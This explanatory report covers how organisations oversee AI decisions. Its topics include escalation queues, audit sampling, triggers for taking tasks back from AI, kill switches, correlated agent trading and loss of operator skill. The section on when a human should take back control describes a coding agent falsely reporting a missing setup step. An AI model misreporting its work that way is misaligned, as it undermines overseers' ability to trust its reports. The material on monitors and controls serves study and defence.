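Hiring after the shock may be too slow. When low interest rates brought US mortgage lenders a flood of applications in 2020, they advertised more than 2.5 times as many loan-officer jobs as a year earlier. But Fuster, Hizmo and colleagues (2021) found in *How Resilient Is Mortgage Credit Supply?* that the pandemic had closed testing and fingerprinting centres, and new loan-officer licences fell by about half that spring. Existing staff took on more work instead, and loans per officer rose from 5.3 a month to more than 8. Lenders that had adopted online technology early didn't expand faster than comparable rivals.

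AI can also help reviewers work faster. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that this relieves an overloaded team only if a case handled with AI takes less human time in total, including time spent repairing the AI's mistakes. Suppose the lender has 1,000 hours of underwriters' time for 1,500 files, and each file takes an hour without help or half an hour with an AI summary. The average has to fall to 40 minutes, so at least two-thirds of the files need a summary. With more than 2,000 files, even summarizing every file would not be enough. The shock may also have made the summaries less reliable, in which case checking them takes longer.

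Tired or hurried reviewers make more mistakes. Wang and Rachev leave out this risk by assuming that people are always right and never slow down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer. When the work exceeds that limit, the organisation has to add reviewers, accept delays or pause low-priority work.

### Sampling what people no longer see

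A higher threshold also reduces what the organisation learns about its AI. In Saketos and colleagues' model, only an expert review shows whether an answer was right. If the first few answers reviewed at some confidence level happen to be right, a simple learning system may overestimate accuracy at that level, stop escalating such answers and never correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by using the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so it escalates more often while it has little evidence.

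They also tested a system that took the AI's confidence at face value. Confidence was measured by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On medical exam questions, the system's avoidable costs were 20 to 65 times those of their best algorithm. The gap was much smaller on mathematics problems, where confidence was a better guide. But these tests kept the AI's accuracy constant. If its accuracy changes, old reviews may mislead even a cautious system, so the system needs a steady supply of new reviews.

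Random sampling provides them and takes little of the reviewers' time. In Wang and Rachev's example, the AI keeps 5.8 cases a minute at a threshold of 0.30. Reviewing 2% of those would use about 2% of the reviewers' capacity.

Sampling is especially important if capacity alone determines the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that tolerates more errors whenever escalations would exceed the review budget. The queue stays short no matter how unreliable the AI becomes, so a short queue is not evidence that the decisions that aren't escalated are safe.

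U.S. Bank ran its checks for money laundering in a similar way from 2009 to 2014. It limited the number of alerts from its monitoring systems to what its staff could handle, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2018). When the bank investigated samples of the transactions that fell outside the limits, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them as suspicious, and once as many as 80%. The bank then stopped sampling instead of hiring more people. Its parent company later agreed to pay $528 million over this and other failings, and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, penalised one of the bank's executives.

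When the bank re-examined six months of transactions without the old limits, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports. About nine in ten of the extra alerts led to no report, but the bank had a legal duty to report the activity behind the rest, and its own samples had shown that the limits were too tight.

### Slower service and refused cases

Delay is a reasonable way to absorb a short surge if waiting does little harm. Fuster and colleagues estimate that US mortgage applications took 11 to 13 days longer at the peak in 2020 than the roughly 48 days they took before the pandemic. But if cases keep arriving faster than people can complete them, the delay keeps growing. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, also requires lenders to tell applicants their decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application.

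Some cases can't wait for a reviewer. *SARC* requires the system to refuse an action if no reviewer can respond while the action is still reversible. This is a sensible default for an AI agent about to transfer money, but for loan applications it would turn away good borrowers whenever the underwriters were busy.

YouTube faced a similar choice in 2020, when the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home. It could remove only the videos that the remaining staff had time to check, or let its automated systems remove more videos without review. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that YouTube chose to rely more on automated removal. Removals more than doubled from one quarter to the next, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube assigned extra resources to appeals, so more of its reviewers' limited time went to removals that uploaders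 had disputed. But uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the appeals don't show how many of the other removals were mistaken.

Limiting demand before cases reach the queue avoids making people wait for a review that may never come. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes giving each submitter an allowance, with an extra cost for submissions beyond it. The lender could instead suspend its deal with the freelancers' website, which had tripled the number of self-employed applicants, until the underwriters clear the backlog.

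## Taking a whole task back from AI and returning it

Escalating single cases isn't enough when the risk scores are wrong or errors have risen nearly everywhere. It also works badly for tasks that don't divide into separate cases. An AI agent writing software takes hundreds of steps on one project, and each step builds on earlier ones, so a programmer who takes over a single step inherits any mistakes the agent made earlier. In these situations, it may be better for a person to take over the whole task and hand it back later.

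### How long a bad period has to last

A handover costs money in both directions. Staff have to leave other work and read up on open files, and someone has to change the software that routes the applications. Suppose the lender also offers furniture loans, with 25 applications a day and the same costs per application as its ordinary personal loans. The model's error rate on them doubles to 12%, so an application costs $64 with the model and $52 with an underwriter. Leaving the model in charge costs an extra 25 × $12 = $300 a day. If moving the task to the underwriters and back costs $2,000, takeover pays only if

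expected length of the bad period > $2,000 ÷ $300 = 6.7 days.

Whether a takeover is worthwhile depends on how much of the disturbance remains when the underwriters take over. If a disturbance lasts ten days and the alarm takes five days to go off, the takeover saves $1,500 but costs $2,000.

The average length of a bad period can also mislead. Suppose four out of five bad periods are software faults that last two days, and the fifth lasts 30 days. The average is 7.6 days, so immediate takeover saves money, but only $280 per alarm. If the lender waits two days, the short faults end by themselves, and it takes over only in the long periods, with 28 days left. That saves $6,400 in one case out of five, or $1,280 per alarm. But if mistakes cost $3,000 a day, waiting is worse, because immediate takeover saves $20,800 per alarm, compared with $16,400 after a two-day wait.

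### Why small changes can move everything

In the basic model of Banerjee and colleagues, the whole task goes to the cheaper performer, because if moving the first 1% of it saves money, so does moving every other 1%. Suppose the underwriters are wrong on 4% of furniture loans. If the AI is wrong on 9.5%, it costs $51.50 an application, 50 cents less than an underwriter, and should handle every application. If its error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, to 9.7%, it costs $52.50, and the whole task should go back to the underwriters. But the move saves only $12.50 a day, so the $2,000 cost of the two handovers would take 160 days to recover.

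This all-or-nothing result depends on costs rising in proportion to the work. If the underwriters could handle ten furniture loans a day in normal hours but needed expensive overtime for the rest, it might be best to move only ten. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that such costs can make the change gradual. They also leave switching costs out of the rule, so it can show whether people or AI would do the work at lower cost, but not whether a handover is worthwhile.

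### Separate triggers for takeover and return

The model and the underwriters cost the same when the model's error rate is 5.6 percentage points above theirs. If the lender used this gap as a single trigger, with underwriters taking over above it and the model resuming below it, small fluctuations near the trigger would keep moving the task back and forth.

The handover cost determines how far apart the triggers for taking over the task and returning it should be. Suppose the lender expects each spell of better or worse performance to last ten days. Taking over for one bad spell requires two handovers, which together cost $2,000, so the underwriters must save more than $200 a day, or $8 an application. Returning the task for one good spell also requires two handovers, so the model must save more than $8 an application. At $500 per error, $8 corresponds to 1.6 percentage points. The lender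 should take over when the gap exceeds 7.2 points, return the task when the gap falls below 4.0, and otherwise leave it where it is.

Two triggers also reduce handovers caused by measurement error. Suppose the true gap is exactly 5.6 points, so every handover is wasted, and outcomes arrive promptly. The lender makes a new estimate of the gap at each review, using the same number of outcomes for the model and the underwriters.

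| Review | Handovers a year, single trigger | Handovers a year, triggers at 4.0 and 7.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, 125 outcomes each | 26 | 16 |
| Every four weeks, 500 outcomes each | 6.5 | 2 |

With weekly reviews, random error in the estimate often exceeds 1.6 points, so separate triggers help only moderately. Reviewing every four weeks works better, but a real deterioration could then cost $300 a day for up to four weeks before anyone acts. After a takeover, the lender also has to keep running the model on new applications, without using its decisions, to measure whether the gap has closed.

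### When one mistake leads to another

In the furniture-loan example, a bad period lasts just as long whoever is in charge. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study tasks where its length does depend on who is in charge. A software agent's mistake can remain in its working record and mislead it later, so an early takeover may prevent further mistakes as well as avoid the harm they would do.

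An agent can cause a state incident, by recording or reporting something false about the project, or an action incident, by attempting something invalid. In one real session, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, even though an earlier search had found the right one. About three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, but the code it had inspected contained that step.

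Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

incident rate = baseline rate + (1 − checking effort) × effect of past incidents.

In the simulation, the baseline rate of state incidents is 0.35 per unit of time, and a project lasts eight units. Checking effort ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, one state incident immediately raises the rate to 0.75, and the rate falls to about 0.43 one unit later.

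Over time, each incident directly causes an average of 0.4 more incidents of its own kind and 0.1 of the other kind. Those 0.5 incidents cause another 0.25, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 incidents, including the first. If clustering is one and a half times as strong, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4. With clustering at its original strength and 90% checking effort, the total is only 1.05. Checking is therefore most valuable when incidents cluster strongly.

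The simulated project has two modes. In human mode, a person directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how much to check. In AI mode, the agent works alone with almost no checking, at less than half the fixed operating cost. A controller sets the rates of takeover and redelegation instead of their exact times. At a takeover rate of 2, for example, the average wait for a person to take over is half a unit of time. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which this setup doesn't provide.

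Each handover costs a fee of 0.20, and keeping the switching rate high has a cost of its own. For a controller with full information, the best rate is

(expected gain from switching − 0.20) ÷ 0.30,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. The controller never starts a takeover unless human control is worth at least 0.20 more than AI control, and never returns the task unless AI control is worth at least 0.20 more. This is another case of separate triggers.

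### Does incident history predict errors?

Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones, using records of 163 coding-agent sessions from five software projects. They fitted two models on 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. The first model used the project, the type of AI system and the time elapsed. The second also used the incidents so far, and it predicted the timing and type of incidents better, raising the log likelihood of the test records by 15.3 nats (90% interval 6.1 to 25.2). This is equivalent to a likelihood about 34% higher per incident. About 10 of the 15.3 nats came from predicting when incidents happened. Incident history also improved predictions by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions in a second dataset of 950 agent runs on tasks with conflicting goals.

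The first result is based on little data, because only 23 of the 52 incidents followed another in the same session. An earlier split of the same sessions left only 20 incidents for testing, and with that split the 95% interval for the gain included zero.

Better prediction also doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because a difficult project could produce many mistakes independently. In that case, recent incidents would still be a useful warning, but checking them would do little to prevent more. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues (2026) that gives better evidence of a causal effect. When the researchers inserted wrong earlier steps into a language model's context, its accuracy on later steps fell. But the tested versions that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, so mistakes may cluster less in agents built on such models.

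### What adaptive control gained in simulation

Yan and colleagues trained a controller by trial and error in their simulator. Its score, in arbitrary units, is the value of the project minus the costs of operation, checking, handovers and instability.

| Controller | Starting with AI in charge | Starting with a person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, with timing of past incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
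| Adaptive, without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI only | −98.1 | – |
| Human only | – | −96.0 |
| Approximate best with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The adaptive controller achieved about 93% of the possible improvement over AI alone and 75% of the possible improvement over a person alone. Switching did not always help, though. This was the only one of the eight learned controllers Yan and colleagues tried that beat permanent human control when a person started in charge. They evaluated only one training run of each controller, so part of the difference may be due to luck in training.

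The share of time under human control changed greatly with the assumptions.

| Setting | Starting with AI in charge | Starting with a person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering at half strength | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Original setting | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Clustering at 1.5 times strength | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Fixed human cost 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Fixed human cost 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Handover fee doubled | 43.0% | 82.5% |

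An organisation that misjudged its labour costs by a quarter could therefore choose almost the opposite arrangement. Doubling the handover fee made the starting point matter much more, because a higher fee moves the triggers apart and keeps the task longer with whoever already has it.

The simulation assumes that the controller sees every incident immediately. Under its formula for how quickly a mistake's effect fades, half of the incidents that the mistake directly causes happen within 1.5 units of time. If nobody noticed the mistake until then, taking over would be too late to prevent those incidents. In the real sessions, reviewers labelled incidents afterwards, sometimes using evidence that appeared only later. Yan and colleagues suggest that such delays may make it worth keeping people involved for longer, rather than waiting for an incident before taking over.

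The simulation also assumes that human checking works and that people don't lose skill while the AI is in charge. Its results support combining incident history with switching costs, but its percentages aren't a staffing guide.

### Triggers and brakes for AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a wider set of triggers for reallocating tasks that people or AI agents pass to one another. External triggers include a changed objective, a service outage, a more urgent job or a security alarm. Others arise from the work itself, when the agent may be too slow, exceed its budget, stop responding or produce an intermediate result that fails a check. Checking intermediate results could catch a mistake long before the final outcome is known.

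How the system should respond to an agent's failure depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. If an agent fails to draft a report, the system can automatically give the job to another agent, but it should stop an agent immediately or call a person after a serious mistake with irreversible payments. Tomašev and colleagues also consider the work lost when a task changes hands halfway through, which favours waiting for a natural break if the delay is safe.

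They warn that a task may go back and forth between two barely qualified performers, and suggest three brakes:

- A cooldown sets a minimum time before the task can move again. For the lender, it should apply only to returning the task to the model, because a cooldown on takeovers would stop people from responding to a new failure.
- Damping limits how much one result can change a performer's record. If each new score has a weight of 10%, an agent with a perfect record needs seven failures in a row to fall below 50%.
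- A fee that rises with each handover moves the triggers further apart. If the lender's handover cost doubled, its triggers for furniture loans would move from 4.0 and 7.2 points to 2.4 and 8.8.

Tomašev and colleagues present these as design proposals and give no test of how well they work together.

### When many firms act at once

A rule that protects one firm can cause harm when many firms follow it at once, as happened when the funds rushed to sell in August 2007. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates this danger for AI agents that manage people's share portfolios. Half of the agents sell when prices become volatile. About 30% follow a loss rule. They halve a client's shareholdings after the portfolio falls 15% from its peak and restore them when it recovers to within 7.5% of that peak. Having separate thresholds for selling and buying back keeps each portfolio from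 repeatedly doing both, but it doesn't stop thousands of portfolios from selling on the same day.

When the agents managed 5% of the market, they pushed share prices down by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When they managed 15%, the drop was at least 2.16%. Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, and the fall from peak to trough was about 8.6 percentage points deeper than the 39.7% in the historical data.

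Kohli then tested ways to reduce the worst five-day falls, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant provider | No measurable effect |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Giving clients' risk rules different settings | −52% |
| Limiting agents' trading when their total volume is high | −35% |
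| The last three together | −63% |

Using more AI providers didn't help because differences of opinion mostly move money from one share to another, while the risk rules force sales of every kind of share. The number of providers matters more when one fails. False information that reached only the dominant provider's agents, about 80% of all agents, lowered prices by up to 1.05%. The same fault at one of ten equal providers lowered them by 0.19%.

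*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that when agents share one underlying AI model, adding more of them doesn't reduce the risk from a fault in that model. A firm that keeps a second agent as a backup should therefore check whether both depend on the same model.

Similarity in calm times can also be a poor guide to behaviour under stress. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which firms trained their trading agents on similar data. The correlation between the firms' positions was about the same in calm and stressed markets, but the risk of simultaneous large losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3%.

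Agents can rush to withdraw their money at the same time even if their models aren't identical. In simulations described by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, investors in a fund learned by trial and error when to withdraw. They all rushed to do so, which left everyone worse off. Investors simulated with language models formed different beliefs about the same situation, which made their behaviour hard to predict.

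Kohli's results also show that the best remedy depends on the trigger. When every agent followed the loss rule, spreading sales over five days reduced the worst falls by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. When every agent responded to volatility, varying the settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while spreading sales reduced them by 19%. A firm that withdraws from the market after a loss should therefore consider doing so in stages, as long as the AI's remaining decisions are safe.

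These percentages are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting a crash. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and trade only 20 large US shares, and the model contains no bargain hunters who might buy when the agents sell. Lenders could face a shortage of underwriters rather than buyers if many of them took tasks back from AI in the same week and tried to hire the same people.

### How trading firms stop their systems

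Trading firms use several layers of stop controls. Before an order reaches an exchange, software rejects it if it's too large, is priced too far from the market, or would take the firm past a limit on its positions or losses. If the problem continues, a kill switch cancels the firm's unexecuted orders and blocks new ones. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

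A kill switch doesn't sell what the firm already owns. If a fund holds $50 million of shares and has placed orders for another $10 million, the switch cancels the orders but leaves the $50 million at risk. A person then has to decide whether to keep, hedge or sell the shares. A control that sells everything automatically would remove that risk for one fund, but it could also set off the kind of joint selling that Kohli simulates.

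Exchanges have their own market-wide controls, such as the pause in US share trading when the market falls 7% in a day. Kohli considers such pauses necessary but late, since much of the damage has happened by then. The limit on agents' trading in Kohli's simulation would act earlier. Once the agents' combined trades reach 20% of a day's normal volume, it caps them at 10%. A stricter version, with a trigger of 10% and a cap of 5%, reduced the worst falls by 59% but was active on more than half of all days. When Kohli combined the original limit with slower trading and varied settings, the limit was active on only 0.7% of days.

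For AI agents outside trading, Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel an agent's permissions, and those of any agents it has passed work to, when its record suddenly worsens or its behaviour looks suspicious. As with a kill switch, cancelling permissions stops new actions but doesn't finish or reverse old ones. If an agent is stopped after paying half of a batch of insurance claims, someone has to find out which claims were paid before paying the rest.

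## Whether people are ready to take over

The lender's rule for takeover assumes that its underwriters are wrong on 4% of ordinary applications. But the model has been deciding those, while the underwriters have worked almost entirely on applications from self-employed people. If the model's error rate doubles to 12%, moving an ordinary application to an underwriter saves $12 if her error rate is still 4%, but nothing if it has risen to 6.4%.

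Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automation in industrial plants and aircraft can leave operators unprepared to take over. Engineers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the system and step in when it fails. A takeover usually happens because something is wrong, so it requires more skill than normal work. Yet automation has removed the daily practice that would have kept the operator skilled.

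An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may also overshoot, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own corrections. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would not have those skills. The lender will face the same problem with underwriters it hires after introducing the model.

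### Attention, skill and reliance

A takeover can fail because the person wasn't paying attention, has forgotten how to do the work, or still trusts the AI when she shouldn't.

Bainbridge cites studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also need to understand what the process is doing now. In plants run by hand, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out.

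Skill fades more slowly, but attention alone can't restore it. People acquire knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily when they seldom use it. An underwriter who reads a manual on ordinary applications doesn't practice using that knowledge or see the results of applying it.

Even an attentive, skilled person can rely on an AI too much or too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. As participants saw its results, they changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose an underwriter believes a model is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get 18 of 20 decisions right. She then sees it get five of ten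 right. Her estimate should fall to (18 + 5) ÷ 30 = 77%, but if she adjusts it only half as much as she should, it falls to 83%. Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks.

People can also react too weakly to an AI's errors without trusting it too much. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid $0.50 for success. People who had seen one failure bid $0.27 on average, and those who had seen five bid $0.21. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, it was worth $0.45 to the first group and $0.25 to the second. The tool was therefore worth 20 cents less to the second group, but their average bid was only 6 cents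 lower. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some of the low bids may reflect doubts about their own ability to use it.

### Giving a task back for ten minutes

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a short period of manual work restores attention. Participants used a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to catch the engine faults that it missed. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. A second group did so only if they had been detecting too few faults. A control group left the task automated throughout.

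All groups missed most faults in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the two groups with adaptive allocation detected significantly more faults than the control group, even though the engine task was automated again.

Papers collected in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) report the size of the effect in an experiment by the same team with the same design, and possibly the same data. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, detected about 35% of the faults before the manual period. In the ten minutes after it, the adaptive groups detected about 60% and the control group about 30%. The difference then shrank. In a further experiment, a second manual period in the third session raised detection again. Experienced pilots also benefited, although they detected more faults to begin with.

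The experiment had only 18 people, about six in each of three groups. Members of the second group took over if they had detected less than 57% of the faults. The average detection rate was far below that, so most of them probably took over anyway, and the experiment can't show whether it's better to test people first. The gain may also have come from a reminder of what a fault looks like rather than from renewed alertness. The experiment measured monitoring over an hour and a half, so it doesn't show how months without practice affect skill.

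In a preliminary analysis of another experiment in Morrison's collection, participants who switched automated steering on and off more often performed worse. The effect seemed smaller when they chose when to switch.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, which changes the division of work during a task. Adaptive automation improved results on measures of safety, such as noticing critical events, by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.55). If scores are normally distributed, the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of those without it. But none of the studies measured long-term skill. Two tested manual work afterwards; one found no difference, and the other suggested a slight decline.

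### Skill after months with AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) in the three months before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjustment for other factors.

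The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, especially if doctors tended to use the AI on certain kinds of patient. A seasonal change or an existing trend could also explain part of the fall.

Even if the AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that a change in doctors' focus or in where they look might be responsible. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like, but long enough to get used to waiting for a mark on the screen. A hospital could check by following the doctors for several weeks after it switches the system off, since their looking habits should recover faster than a lost skill would.

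### When the AI's advice becomes worse

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public datasets, covering 1,074 participants, to measure how well people perform when AI advice is wrong. In the chess dataset, participants chose moves in 30 positions with an AI's help. For one group, the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th position.

| Positions | Good final moves |
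|---|---|
| 11–20, before the drop | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 32.8% |

Right after the drop, participants did about as well as if they had accepted every suggestion. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion hardly changed in quality, so they had not become worse at chess. They adapted a little in the last five positions, but only about four of the 48 participants with a usable baseline got back to 90% of their earlier performance. Ten positions are too few to show whether the others would have recovered.

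Liu also divided each group's later performance by its performance before the drop and averaged the results. For the chess players, this gives (20.8 ÷ 69.6 + 32.8 ÷ 69.6) ÷ 2 = 38.5%. A firm can use this measure to compare two ways of presenting the same AI's advice, because it reflects both how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover.

Other datasets recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's advice. The table covers only cases in which the advice was wrong.

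| Task | Participants | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 non-experts | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 223 professionals | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Trip planning | 258 online participants | 47.3% | 45.7% |

Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by 17 percentage points in art and 7 in dermatology. The dermatology participants had an average of 15.5 years' experience, which may have protected them, but they also rarely took advice, whether right or wrong. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% in art.

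Blanket distrust is a poor remedy because it also means rejecting the AI's correct advice. In the art dataset, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (the correlation was −0.42). Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no files and an underwriter on 70, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 38 files, and the AI is right on 24 of them. If she ignores the AI, she gets ten fewer files right than if she always follows it. If a shock lowers the AI's accuracy to 60%, ignoring it becomes better than always following it. But they now disagree on 46 files, and the AI is still right on 18 of them. Spending extra time on the disputed files would let her catch some of her own errors on those 18.

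### How delegation can become hard to reverse

The lender compares the underwriters with the model before it moves work, so the comparison changes if the underwriters lose skill. Suppose their error rate on ordinary applications has risen from 4% to 8%, which raises the cost of each application they handle from $52 to $72. The model's error rate then doubles to 12%, which raises its cost per application to $64. The lender is now right to leave the work with a bad model, because the underwriters would cost more. If they had stayed in practice, the lender could have moved the work to them and paid $52 per application.

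Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how this can happen gradually. A person has skill s, the AI has skill a, and the person delegates a share d of the work. All three lie between 0 and 1. Over time,

change in skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − Δds],

change in delegation = κd(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first equation, the person learns from the work she does herself and forgets because of the work she delegates, and Δ sets how strongly she forgets. In the second, (1 − s)² and (1 − a)² are the expected losses from her work and the AI's. She delegates more whenever the AI's loss is smaller than hers, and κ sets how quickly.

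Suppose a = 0.5, Δ = 2 and a person starts out exactly as skilled as the AI. If she delegates 30% of the work, the bracket in the first equation is 0.7 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05. Her skill rises above the AI's, so she delegates less, practises more and improves further. If she delegates 40%, the bracket is −0.10. Her skill falls below the AI's, so she delegates more and loses more skill. The dividing line is delegating one-third of the work. Huang and Vishnoi prove that nearly every starting point leads either to full skill with no delegation or to no skill with full delegation.

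If the person always delegates the same share, the two extremes don't arise. Skill settles at (1 − d) ÷ (1 − d + Δd), which is 0.54 when that share is 30%. A limit on delegation could therefore prevent the downward path. In this example, a cap of 30% would eventually bring even a very unskilled person up to 0.54, just above the AI. The limit would have to be much stricter with a better AI. With a = 0.8, the dividing line for someone who matches the AI falls from 33% to 11%, so people would have to do most of the work themselves to keep up.

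Huang and Vishnoi also prove that delegation can improve performance at first but later leave the person worse off than if she had never used AI. The proof assumes that people who practise alone approach perfection while the AI's skill stays fixed below it. If an AI is better than any person can become, losing skill lowers performance only when the AI fails. The model has not been fitted to human data, so a firm can't use its percentages to decide how much work to keep with people.

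### People whose accuracy changes during the day

Human accuracy also varies over hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. For every 1,000 healthy women, that means about 283 false alarms instead of 173. The drop in specificity alone doesn't show that the radiologists became less accurate overall, because a reader who flags more cases may also catch more cancers.

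Ordinary learning to defer treats a person's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed. Mou and colleagues let this accuracy change over time by adding a component with memory that takes in each case and the person's latest known result. The system gets a new result only when it defers a case to the person, so between deferrals it uses the last one.

They first tested this on pictures of ten kinds of object, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators.

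| Simulated expert | Ordinary deferral | With memory and feedback | With memory, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from learning when each expert usually gets worse, because removing the feedback reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. A manager might therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable that gives people the hardest files when they are usually at their best. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, adding as much as 0.58 points during a temporary drop in one expert's accuracy.

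Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but with only 200 answers each, the smallest gain could be due to chance. The method also ranked chest X-rays more accurately. In one of two tests, the chance that an X-ray with a given finding scored higher than one without it rose from 79% to 84%. However, the radiologist was simulated, and Mou and colleagues had deliberately exaggerated the changes in accuracy.

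The method assumes that the right answer for each case doesn't change over time, so it copes better with a tired underwriter than with a jump in rents. During a shock, both problems can occur at once if underwriters work overtime just as the model becomes unreliable. Sending fewer files to a tired person then leaves more files to an unreliable model. A system that rarely defers to an underwriter also can't detect when she has recovered, so it needs to send her an occasional case. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could misuse the records of people's accuracy to monitor individual workers.

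### Practice, drills and notice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The lender's random audits already provide some practice. If the lender has seven underwriters, 15 audits a day give each about two ordinary files. A more thorough option is to have each underwriter decide eight ordinary applications alone one day a month. An underwriter costs $18 more per application than the model, so this adds 7 × 8 × $18 = $1,008 a month, or about $12,100 a year, and also delays the underwriters' other work.

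If a shock makes the lender move its 1,000 worst ordinary files to the underwriters each month, an error rate of 8% instead of 4% costs it an extra $20,000 a month (1,000 × 4% × $500). Practice that prevents this pays for itself if the lender has a month-long shock about every 20 months. Nobody knows whether one day of practice a month is enough. The underwriters also need feedback on their practice. Repayment records take a year, so the lender should verify some of the applicants' incomes and show the underwriters what they missed.

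Drills can cover situations that normal work doesn't. The lender could replay files from an earlier downturn, insert wrong recommendations partway through, and record how far the underwriters' accuracy falls and how quickly it recovers. The drill should include correct recommendations too, or it will reward people for ignoring the AI. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Teaching people about their own limits may not help much. In the logical-reasoning dataset that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made overconfident and underconfident people better at judging their own performance, but their accuracy on cases with wrong advice hardly changed.

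The wrong recommendations should appear only in the drill. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if someone deliberately made it fail more often, and mistakes in live decisions would harm the lender's applicants.

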